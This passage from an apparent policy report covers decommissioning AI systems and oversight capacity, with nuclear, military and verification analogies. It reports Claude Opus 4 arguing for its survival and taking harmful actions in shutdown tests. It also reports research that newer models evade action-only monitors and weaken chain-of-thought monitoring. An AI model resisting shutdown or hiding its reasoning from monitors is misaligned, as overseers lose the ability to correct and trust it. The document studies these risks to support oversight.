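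In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament campaigner, proposed that countries scrap every nuclear weapon and keep only regulated preparations for building them as a reserve. If one country rearmed, the others would follow, so none could expect to gain by cheating. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." An American report of 1946 had proposed something similar. An international authority would spread nuclear plants among the major countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would soon face others that had seized theirs.

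The strategist Thomas Schelling objected that such a world would be very dangerous in a crisis. Each government would rush to rearm for fear that the others had already begun, and the first to finish might attack before its rivals caught up. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, added that countries would compete in peacetime to shorten the time they needed to rearm. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on the subject, replied that governments were "highly unlikely" to adopt plans to fire weapons as they reassembled them. Ford doubts this. He argues that the faster country would have a strong motive to strike, regardless of its official plans, unless the slower country's factories could survive an attack. Even so, he thinks stored or potential weapons can help countries make smaller cuts safely.

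Two states that put AI tools for attacking computer networks on standby would have the same problem, but with less time to respond. A restart could take hours, and the first state to finish might disable the computers the other needed. Weights are more stabilising than factories in one respect, because an owner can hide copies in several places and an attacker can't be sure of destroying them all. But large computing centres are hard to hide, and each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. The two states would be safer if both kept only the data and the training recipe, since retraining takes weeks or months, but each would need some way to check that the other had done so. Purely defensive tools, such as email filters, pose much less of this problem because restarting them first gives nobody a reason to attack.

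### Why saved weights are not a reserve

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly or used significantly inside the company. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons. Some users value particular old models, researchers can still learn from them, and some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. The models might also have interests that matter morally, which the company calls the most speculative reason.

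Anthropic describes preserving weights as a "low-cost first step". Keeping old models available to the public is much more expensive, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic has done this for one model, Claude Opus 3, which paying subscribers can still use after its retirement on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not committing to do the same for every model.

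The promise is useful because it means the file will probably exist, but it gives a security agency no right to use the file. Anthropic has not promised to run an old model for any customer, or to do so within a set time. A version made for a single government customer may not be covered, because it is not public and may not be widely used inside the company. The promise also lapses if the company fails, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a supplier can quickly become unavailable for other reasons.

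Even an agency that holds the weights itself has only one of the eight parts. Without the old system's settings and software that can load the weights, they are as unusable as the American warheads without the missiles. A reader commenting on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, which should use little computing power but would cost more if the supporting software proved hard to install. For a security agency, that difficulty is the best reason to run trial restarts, since they would reveal the problem while there was still time to fix it.

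The agency can ask for more when it signs the contract. Rhonda Farrell, a consultant writing for GovLoop, recommends clauses on data export, support during a handover and model escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the model and releases it under agreed conditions. Vought tells civilian agencies to keep sufficient rights to government data and to consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. A supplier of a leading model may refuse escrow because the weights are its most valuable property, in which case the agency would need a second supplier as its fallback.

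### How Britain kept its crews without aircraft

Britain once did the reverse of storing weights when it gave up the equipment but kept the people. In 2010 it retired its Nimrod MR2 maritime patrol aircraft, which hunted submarines and helped to protect Britain's own nuclear-armed ones. It also cancelled the replacement, the MRA4, which was very late, was far over budget and had aerodynamic problems. The government accepted that no combination of its other ships and aircraft could fully cover the gap. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 7th February 2013* (2013) records a debate in which an MP quoted a retired air vice-marshal's warning that helicopters have limited range and make enough noise in the water for a submarine to detect them.

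From 2012, a scheme called Seedcorn placed British aircrew with the air forces of Australia, Canada and New Zealand and with the US Navy. It covered 33 people in its first year at a cost of £3.2 million, according to FlightGlobal's *UK left exposed by Nimrod cancellation*. *Harvesting the Rewards of Multinational Cooperation* (Paget, 2021) reports that it had cost £14.1 million by June 2016, less than 0.5% of the £3 billion that Britain then spent on nine P-8 Poseidon aircraft. Some of the crews had already flown more than 1,000 hours on American Poseidons. The first British Poseidon flew an operational mission on 3 August 2020, tracking a Russian warship.

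The aircraft manufacturer Airbus had predicted that the old Nimrod crews would no longer be available after five years. It was also urging Britain to restore the capability, which might have brought it orders. Britain extended the scheme instead, and UK Defence Journal's *Maritime patrol aircraft capability regenerated* reports that 32 people were still abroad when it did so. FlightGlobal's *UK's Seedcorn MPA project renewed* explains that they served in test units and took no part in their hosts' frontline operations. The RAF still had to send 38 members of its first Poseidon squadron to Florida for training in 2019.

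Nobody knows how much longer the return would have taken without Seedcorn, but Paget judges that the benefits outweighed the cost. Canada thought well enough of the scheme to borrow its name. In 2025, a Canadian "Seedcorn" team was training with the RAF to prepare for Canada's Poseidons, according to Aurora Newspaper's *RAF, RCAF blend ‘right mix’ as P8 conversion courses continue* (2025).

The scheme did not shorten the other delays. Britain took five years to decide to buy new aircraft and almost five more to put one into use. In 2013 James Arbuthnot, who chaired the Commons defence committee, had doubted that the ministry could buy aircraft as fast as it assumed.

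An agency that retires an AI tool could lend a few analysts to an ally or another department that still runs a similar one. The analysts would stay in practice and learn how newer models behave, which they could not do by maintaining an archive. The host would have to trust them with classified work, and its tool would have to be close enough to the retired one for their skills to transfer. The arrangement would also fail if every potential host retired its tool at the same time.

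### Naming an owner and fixing the conditions for return

UNIDIR calls current practice in decommissioning AI opaque. Official guidance exists for AI in general, but it is brief. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising, asks organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. A full procedure has nine steps. Their order matters because the operator should prove it can restart the system before destroying anything.

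The operator begins by naming one owner with authority over the network, the contract, the archive and the money. Britain had no such owner for maritime surveillance. The defence committee found that no single person in the ministry was responsible for it and called this a weakness. The government disagreed, and MPs heard that an "informal group of Ministers" was in charge. An auditor can check whether a retired system has a real owner by asking in writing who could order a restart tonight. If two offices claim the power, or nobody replies, the system has no real owner.

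The owner then fixes the conditions for return. NIST's *Manage* recommends setting criteria for putting a withdrawn system back into use, and keeping evidence of why it was withdrawn. A usable condition names an event, a decision-maker and a deadline. For example, if two allied agencies report a particular kind of attack within 90 days, the network commander has a week to decide on a restart. Britain's condition was much vaguer. Ministers said in 2011 that more money would be needed if threats emerged that they could no longer manage in the same way. According to UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on Future Maritime Surveillance* (2012), the ministry denied that it needed a patrol aircraft but admitted that not having one was a risk. To test whether a condition is too vague, the owner can have two officials read the same imaginary reports and separately say whether they would restart the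 system. If their answers differ, the condition needs rewriting.

US federal rules offer a model for handling AI systems that fail to comply. Vought's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo requires agencies to have a plan to suspend any "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public, if it performs poorly, until it meets the requirements again. If an agency can't adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the system altogether. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The law-firm briefing *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB. These rules do not cover AI in national security systems, so intelligence agencies and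 armed forces need another source for their conditions for suspending or ending use.

The reason for withdrawing a model can stop applying. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contract terms for language models, based on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. An agency that ends a contract under those terms in 2027 might find in 2028 that the objection no longer applies. If the file records only that the model was "non-compliant", a later official will not know whether to bring it back.

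### Changing over and withdrawing in stages

Next, the operator runs the old system alongside whatever will replace it, whether another model or a team of people. The comparison needs more cases than most managers expect. If the replacement misses 1% of real threats, the chance that it gets through 300 of them without a miss is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Catching all of 300 threats is therefore fairly good evidence that a replacement's miss rate is below 1%, but 30 threats are too few to show much, because a replacement with a 1% miss rate would catch them all about three times in four. A network with ten real intrusions a month would take two and a half years to produce 300, so the operator has to plant realistic test cases. These should include attacks that are new to both systems.

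A comparison can also mislead if the two sides are not independent. Analysts may look at the old system's answers before giving their own, or engineers may have trained the new model on the old one's output. Unusually close agreement is a warning sign, especially when both sides make the same mistakes. Somebody should investigate every disagreement, because the old system may be the one that is wrong.

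Withdrawal then proceeds in stages, by unit or by task. NIST advises organisations to keep backup systems and to set thresholds in advance for taking a system out of use. The owner can also set thresholds for reversing each stage of a planned withdrawal, so that the decision doesn't depend on who complains loudest. The owner might agree, for instance, to restore the tool to a unit if its backlog doubles or if reviewers find more than a certain number of missed warnings in a week.

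Some units will appear to have moved when they have not. They may keep a private connection to the old system or ask colleagues elsewhere to run searches for them. Traffic in the old system's access logs will then fall more slowly than the number of approved users. Withdrawals can also stall near the end, when only the hardest cases remain. Progress reports that give the same percentage three months in a row, without listing the remaining systems, are a sign that nobody is working on those systems.

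### Archiving the system and testing a restart

If the operator plans to keep an archive, it should make and test the archive before shutting anything down permanently. The archive should contain the weights, the program that runs them, the exact versions of all supporting software, the settings and standing instructions, the test cases and a list of known faults. NIST also includes predictions, explanations and the usernames and passwords needed to run the system. The passwords should be kept in a separate safe, so that someone who steals the archive doesn't get them too. The operator should also calculate a checksum for each file, a short number computed from its contents, and recalculate it later to check that the file hasn't changed.

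Encryption protects the archive, but losing the key has the same effect as deleting the archive. The operator can split the key among five custodians so that any three can open the archive. A dishonest custodian then can't open it alone, and if two custodians leave or die, the other three can still open it.

The operator should run the restart test on a clean machine with no connection to the old network. A common cause of failure is a hidden dependence on an outside service, such as a supplier's licence server that the program contacts each time it starts. If the program can't reach the server, it will stop with an error message or hang while it waits for a reply, which is much more serious during an attack than in a test. The restored copy's answers may also differ slightly from the original's because different chips round numbers differently, so the operator should decide beforehand how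 much variation to accept.

Poor records and the loss of experienced staff can delay a restart, as they did with Fogbank. The owner should therefore repeat the restore test after every major change to the network and compare the result with the conditions for return. If a restore that took three days now takes three weeks, the archive is less ready for use, even though nobody has changed it.

### Revoking access, wiping media and accounting for copies

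Once a restart has worked, the operator revokes access. Users' accounts are easy to close, but suppliers may also have remote connections for maintenance, other programs log in with their own machine accounts, and an AI agent may hold passwords for email, databases or software tools. A successful login after the closing date means that some access was not revoked. The operator can also monitor the system's old address, recording every attempt to reach it without replying. Those attempts reveal forgotten programs and intruders.

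It is safer to revoke an AI agent's passwords before telling the agent it will be replaced. In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no others. Invented scenarios are weak evidence of how a deployed system would behave, but an operator loses nothing by revoking the passwords first, and an agent without them can do little damage.

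The operator then wipes the storage media, but only after lawyers and investigators confirm that they have what they need. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Solid-state drives also keep spare areas that ordinary overwriting misses. The safest approach is to encrypt the drives from the start, so that destroying every copy of the key makes the contents unreadable, and to shred the drives that held the most sensitive material. The usual failure is to miss a drive, such as a faulty one that technicians replaced a year earlier and put in a cupboard. An auditor can find a missed drive by comparing the serial numbers on purchase records with those on destruction certificates.

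Accounting for copies is harder, because there may be legitimate ones in backups, on developers' laptops, at a supplier's test centre and on an ally's network. Engineers may also have adapted the model for another purpose, and the adapted version contains most of the original. In the United States, Vought requires civilian agencies to share custom-built AI code, including weights, across the government while it is in active use, and to publish it where practicable, with exceptions for security and legal restrictions. An agency can ask other agencies to delete their copies, but it can't recall a published model.

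A list of copies is of little value if it contains only what people chose to report, so the operator should check it against records of large file transfers and the contents of backup systems. The operator can also make a tiny, harmless change to the weights for each recipient, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. myctrl.tools' *GV-1.7-002*, a copy of one of NIST's recommendations for generative AI, includes data leakage after decommissioning in its list of considerations. Even a careful count can satisfy only the owner, and a rival would need other evidence.

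### Placing the staff and preventing leaks

The last step, finding the staff other work, has to start on the first day. Good engineers and analysts leave soon after they hear that a system is closing, and the operator needs them for every other step. It can offer a bonus for staying until the restart test, a post elsewhere in the organisation, or a placement with an ally, along the lines of Seedcorn. It should also keep a list of former staff who would help in an emergency and call them every year. If fewer answer, or a restart test takes much longer without them, the operator is losing the skills it would need to restart the system.

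A capability can also reach someone hostile through former staff or forgotten copies. Governments faced this danger when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, leaving its nuclear weapons in four new countries and thousands of weapons scientists about to lose their pay. That autumn, the US Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its budget on helping to secure and dismantle the weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the law, and the effort became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction.

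The United States paid for secure railway wagons, storage containers, fences and the destruction of missiles and silos. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the warheads on their territory back to Russia, including more than 3,000 from long-range weapons. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan, after the Kazakh government asked for help. The results are easy to count, and the work removed material that a thief could have used.

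The results for expertise are harder to judge. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, but nobody can know how many of them would have sold their skills abroad without the money.

The programme's physical measures carry over to AI better than its grants do. An operator closing an AI system needs the same inventories, locks and guarded transport, and needs them sooner, because an engineer can carry two terabytes out in a pocket, which no Soviet scientist could do with a missile. Pay is less of a problem, since people with these skills can usually find well-paid civilian work. A leak is more likely to come from an engineer who takes a legitimate job with a foreign company and brings along the methods, or from a contractor who keeps a copy because nobody asked for it back. Exit interviews, signed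 returns of equipment and a check on large downloads in each person's final months cost little. The download check should also cover the weeks before the closure is announced, because staff often guess that it is coming.

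## Retiring the capacity to oversee AI

An organisation can retire the people and tools that watch its AI systems, but it then loses its best way of noticing if that was a mistake. After Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors, shooting victims still arrived at hospitals, so researchers could debate the effects without the sensors' data. If a company switches off the monitor on its coding agents and an agent copies customer records to the wrong place, the company may never find out. Its count of recorded incidents will drop to zero, and a manager could take that as proof that the monitor was unnecessary.

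The warning-time test fails here too, because without oversight nobody may recognise the threat until the damage is done. Even a monitor that can be restored in a week would then come back too late. The problem is less serious for harms that outsiders can see, such as a crashed vehicle or a wrongly refused benefit, because victims and journalists will report some of them. It is worst for harms with no obvious victim, such as an agent quietly weakening a security setting.

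### What rebuilding would take

A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that checks what another AI system does and alerts a person or blocks the action. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitors may need to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, and warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An engineer can reinstall the software in days, but the monitor also needs access to the monitored system's logs, reviewers who can judge its alerts, and recent examples of misconduct to test it on. A monitor collects those examples as it runs, so a year without one leaves a permanent gap in the record.

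Testing offices try systems out before people rely on them. Rebuilding such an office requires specialists, secure rooms, past test results and the right to see a system early enough to change it. In the United States, getting a security clearance alone delays a new engineer's useful work by most of a year, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

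A public regulator has legal powers to demand information, order changes and impose fines. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives the European Commission such powers over developers of general-purpose models. To restore a regulator after abolishing it, a government would need a new law and a budget, and there would probably be several years of court cases over what the law means. Companies that had got used to working without a regulator would lobby against its return.

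A testing institute can't take a regulator's place. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the British institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. The institute can publish a dangerous fault it finds, but it can't order the developer to fix it.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose auditors pick 300 of an AI agent's tasks at random, check each one thoroughly and find no incidents. An agent with a 1% incident rate would pass this audit only about 5% of the time, so 1% is roughly the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result. The arithmetic is the same as for a replacement that catches 300 threats in a row.

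Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high an incident rate could be after a clean audit. If n checks find no incidents, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean checks, the limit is about 1%, so an agent that carries out 50,000 tasks a month could still be causing as many as 500 incidents a month.

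That assumes the auditors would recognise every incident. If they rely on a monitor that catches only 60% of them, the limit becomes

3 ÷ (300 × 0.6) ≈ 1.7%

or more than 800 incidents a month. At a catch rate of 10% the limit is 10%, and at 1% the clean record would be compatible with an incident in nearly every task.

These limits are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. But they can be too low if their assumptions fail. The tasks must be a random sample of the agent's future work, so a check of routine jobs in March is weak evidence about unusual ones in June. The incidents must also be independent of one another. If the 300 tasks came from ten projects, and the agent either misbehaves throughout a project or not at all, the auditors have in effect made only ten checks, and the limit is about 26%.

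Showing that a disaster is rare takes far more evidence. If the monitor catches 60% of incidents, the auditors would need 500,000 clean tasks to show that incidents happen in fewer than one task in 100,000. Few organisations could collect that many before the agent or its work changed, so a clean record can almost never justify retiring a monitor that guards against catastrophe.

### Stronger evidence

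The most direct way to measure the monitor's 60% catch rate is to plant faults and count how many it finds. Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate. If the monitor catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and at 36% the upper limit on the incident rate rises to 2.8%. If it catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%, and the upper limit at 50% is 2%.

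People who didn't build the monitor should design the faults, because its builders will tend to think of the ones it already catches. Even then, planted faults can make the monitor look better than it is. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report drawing on 25 interviews with experts, notes that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The experts disagreed about how much to conclude from scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving.

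If another monitor is going to take over, the operator can run both on the same tasks for a few months without showing either one's alerts to the team that handles the other's. Say the old monitor finds 12 real incidents and the new one finds 10, with six found by both. The old monitor caught six of the new one's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 60%, and the new one caught six of the old one's 12, or 50%. The estimated total is

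12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two monitors found 16 different incidents between them, so both missed about four more. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will be too low if the monitors tend to miss the same kinds of incident, which is likely if the same company built them from similar models. The operator should also look closely at the six incidents that only the old monitor found, since nobody would have noticed them after the changeover.

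Independent reviewers are also needed, because the team running an AI system benefits from a good result and the team running the monitor wants to keep its job. The reviewers should choose the sample themselves, see the raw logs and be free to publish what they find.

Some oversight can be retired safely. If a company has shut down an agent and revoked its access, it no longer needs to monitor that agent, although investigators may still need the monitor's records. A monitor can also do more harm than good if it raises so many false alarms that reviewers stop reading them.

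### The Pentagon's test office

The largest recent cut to a testing body was at the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over failed weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. It checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. AI is only part of its work, but the office is the main independent check on whether the department's new systems do what their makers promise.

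In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a Department of Defense memo of 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He gave it seven days to issue the redundancy notices and end its support contracts. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

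The cut removed about half of the office's staff or three-quarters of its authorised civilian posts, depending on the starting point used. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the whole staff at 94, including military personnel.

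The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June. Some programmes left the list because they had ended or merged with others, and some because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes for each authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

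By January 2026 the office had regained some of the posts it lost, with 45 authorised civilian posts, 50% more than in June 2025. GAO's breakdown by subject shows that the recovery was uneven. Cyber assessment, cut from ten posts to five, was back up to nine, but land warfare had only five of its former 19. Restoring a post also doesn't bring back the person who held it, or that person's tacit knowledge.

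Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The memo also stopped the contract with the institute that managed central test data. The contract ended within a week, which left no time to find out what depended on it, and staff lost access to the data for about two months.

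Hegseth's case is based on speed and duplication, and it has some merit. The armed services run their own operational tests, which DOT&E oversees, so two sets of people look at the same weapon. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The Pentagon can also be very slow. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Soldiers can die while a useful weapon waits for approval, and those deaths don't appear in test reports either.

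The critics reply that the second look is valuable because the service that buys a weapon wants it to pass. In an August 2026 letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the two congressional armed services committees complained that the department had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts, and asked who had calculated the $300 million. They also objected that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July, which made it harder for outsiders to judge the weapons or the office.

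No one has measured how the cuts affected the weapons. GAO's account of the risks relies largely on the remaining staff, who have reason to want more colleagues, although the shorter list and the two months without data are documented. Congress had ordered the office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) found that the office had missed the deadline and still not delivered the report by May. The promised savings are just as hard to confirm. Measuring the harm would require recording the faults that troops find in weapons DOT&E no longer oversees and comparing them with faults in weapons it still oversees, and the office now has fewer people to do that.

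### Waivers, and the offices that studied civilian harm

In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory testing, contracting and hiring rules. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were "long overdue for removal", but object that a waiver can't supply missing engineers, computers or test methods. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office, which had begun writing clearer test procedures in the spring, lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

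Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the argument doesn't depend on hostility to military AI. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up accreditation by giving fast-changing models provisional approval, while keeping a separate test of whether the model does its job. Maven shows why that test is needed. In the most recent public figures, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same exercises. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but nobody outside the programme can tell.

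Kane and Chaudhry don't name any test that the board has waived, so the effect on safety is unknown. A waiver is at least easier to reverse than a redundancy, if somebody records it. If each waiver had an expiry date and a named official responsible, the department could later compare the systems that skipped a test with those that took it.

Former officials have also disputed whether the Pentagon's changes speed up AI adoption. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office from the top level of the department into the research branch. Officials promised an "AI-first push" with no extra layers of review. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, predicted that the move would slow adoption because the office would have to go through the normal budget process. Plumb used to run the office, so she may be inclined to defend its rank. Both writers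 argue that the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly and still use it responsibly.

The Pentagon has also cut back the offices that study harm to civilians. It had expanded this work after an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In 2022 Congress established one of the new bodies, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, in law. In early 2025 the department moved to close the centre and a related policy office, as Hegseth pushed for a more lethal force with fewer constraints on commanders. The centre was meant to find errors that recur across many operations. Commanders and military lawyers also have a duty to protect civilians, but they work on one operation at a time.

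An American strike on an Iranian school in 2026 shows why such specialists are needed. It killed 156 people, including 120 children, and some observers suspected an AI error. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need to understand both the strike records and the software, and to start before the logs disappear. No published figure isolates the effect of the closures on civilian deaths. Producing one would require careful counts of those deaths, which were part of the work the department cut.

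### The American and British AI institutes

The US government's centre for testing AI models began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official spoke of coordination problems. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

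Moving closer to the president could give the testers more influence, since their warnings would pass through fewer offices. It also puts them under people who may want a particular model released. Without published results, outsiders can't tell which of these is happening, or whether the centre is testing more models than ever or hardly any.

In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The history of DOT&E suggests that this would protect the centre less than it seems to. DOT&E has had a legal basis since 1983 and still lost most of its civilian posts within weeks. A law intended to preserve oversight would also need to set a minimum for staff or budget and require the office to publish its findings.

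Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and dropped bias and free speech from its work. But AISI still publishes results that are awkward for developers, and calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. A new name is therefore weak evidence that a government is retiring its oversight. Better evidence is how many models testers examine, how much access they get and what results they publish.

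### Oversight that fades without a decision

Oversight can also weaken even when nobody cuts it. Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work, and monitors read this text for signs of trouble. For example, OpenAI's monitor on its coding agents checks their actions and recorded reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called this a "new and fragile opportunity". It recommended that developers consider how their choices might damage the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

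*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2026 many of the properties that let AISI's testers monitor leading models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over the reasoning they do write when instructed to use it. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were tested with their safeguards off or with special instructions, so the results don't show how often these behaviours occur in normal use.

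凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the British findings, says that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both acknowledged that recent models are harder to monitor. It also reports AISI's view that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but that the trend shows no sign of reversing by itself.

The cause appears to be ordinary progress. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that models with better initial training can do more without written reasoning. Later training can also give them more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. A company that buys the best model available may therefore weaken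 its oversight with each upgrade.

Other methods can't yet make up for the loss. Researchers can examine a model's internal computations, watch its actions or follow the messages agents send one another. AISI concluded in May that the newer techniques were not mature enough to compensate if the existing ones weakened. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because few people routinely track the properties that oversight depends on. Experts still disagree about whether monitoring a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm.

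The danger for an operator is that the monitor's catch rate can fall while the dashboard still shows no incidents. If an upgrade to the agent cuts the catch rate from 60% to 30%, the upper bound on the incident rate after 300 tasks with no flagged incidents doubles from 1.7% to 3.3%. The operator can detect this only by planting new faults after every change of model and counting how many the monitor catches. It should do so before dismissing any human reviewers on the grounds that the monitor has made them redundant.

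## Verifying that a rival has drawn down too

A government that wants to know whether a rival has given up an AI capability has to rely on what the rival shows it and what its own spies find. It can't plant faults and count how many are caught, as a company can when it doubts its own monitor. It needs an answer before it retires a matching capability. If two states both scrap the tools they built to attack each other's networks, both are safer, but a state that does so alone may only make itself weaker.

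Verification means checking, by inspection or measurement, that a party has done what it declared. Diplomats usually mention it together with irreversibility, but Cliff and colleagues want to treat the two separately. Verification can detect an attempt to rearm, and the risk of detection may deter one, but inspectors can't stop a determined government from rearming. Verification also needs penalties, since a state that expects no punishment has little reason to fear detection.

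The warning-time test gives a rough idea of how much inspections help. Suppose two states would each need 18 months to rebuild a capability, and one of them starts in secret. Without inspections, the other may find out only when the finished system appears, which leaves it 18 months behind. If inspectors notice within three months and the government reacts at once, it will be three months behind. Inspections can't remove that remaining gap, because both states take equally long to rebuild, so the honest state needs a hedge or some other defence that would hold for three months.

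### How inspectors watched missiles burn

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Within three years the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, as Richter recounts in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

Each side first declared what missiles and equipment it had and where, and in July and August 1988 inspectors visited the other side's bases to confirm the figures. The Soviet Union had missiles and equipment at 133 sites, and the United States at 34. Each side then moved its missiles to a few elimination facilities and reported each move.

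The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, prescribes how to destroy each type of item. Crews burned or blew up the Soviet SS-20 and crushed its front section. They sliced American cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They cut launching mechanisms in two at places that were not joints, so nobody could bolt the halves together again, and sawed at least 78 centimetres off the back of each SS-20 launch vehicle. An inspector confirmed the type and number of items beforehand and watched any missile stage being burned until the fire was out. A representative of each side then signed to confirm the result.

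Short-notice visits were meant to catch anything held back. Inspectors announced their arrival in the country at least 16 hours ahead, but named the site only after they had landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site. At first, each side could make 20 such visits a year. If the Americans had chosen at random among all 133 Soviet sites, any one site would have had about a 15% chance of a visit in a given year. Satellites and permanent teams of up to 30 inspectors helped to make up for this limited coverage. The teams were stationed outside the gates of one missile plant in each country, according to FAS. By the time inspections ended in May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to International Information Programs, an arm of the US State Department.

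The INF Treaty let the owner remove the nuclear device and guidance system before destroying a missile, so the two powers destroyed the large, countable parts and kept the small, secret ones. The treaty also didn't cover similar missiles belonging to West Germany and four Soviet allies, which those countries destroyed by 2002 without INF inspectors.

START, the 1991 treaty on longer-range weapons, relied more on satellites. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996), a country scrapping a missile silo had to remove the door and either dig the silo out to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. It then had to leave the hole open for 90 days so that the other side could photograph it. Crews scrapping a bomber cut off the tail and wings, cut the fuselage in two, and left the pieces in view for 90 days,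 according to the copy of the rules at FAS. Mobile missiles are much easier to hide than silos, so inspectors attended their destruction.

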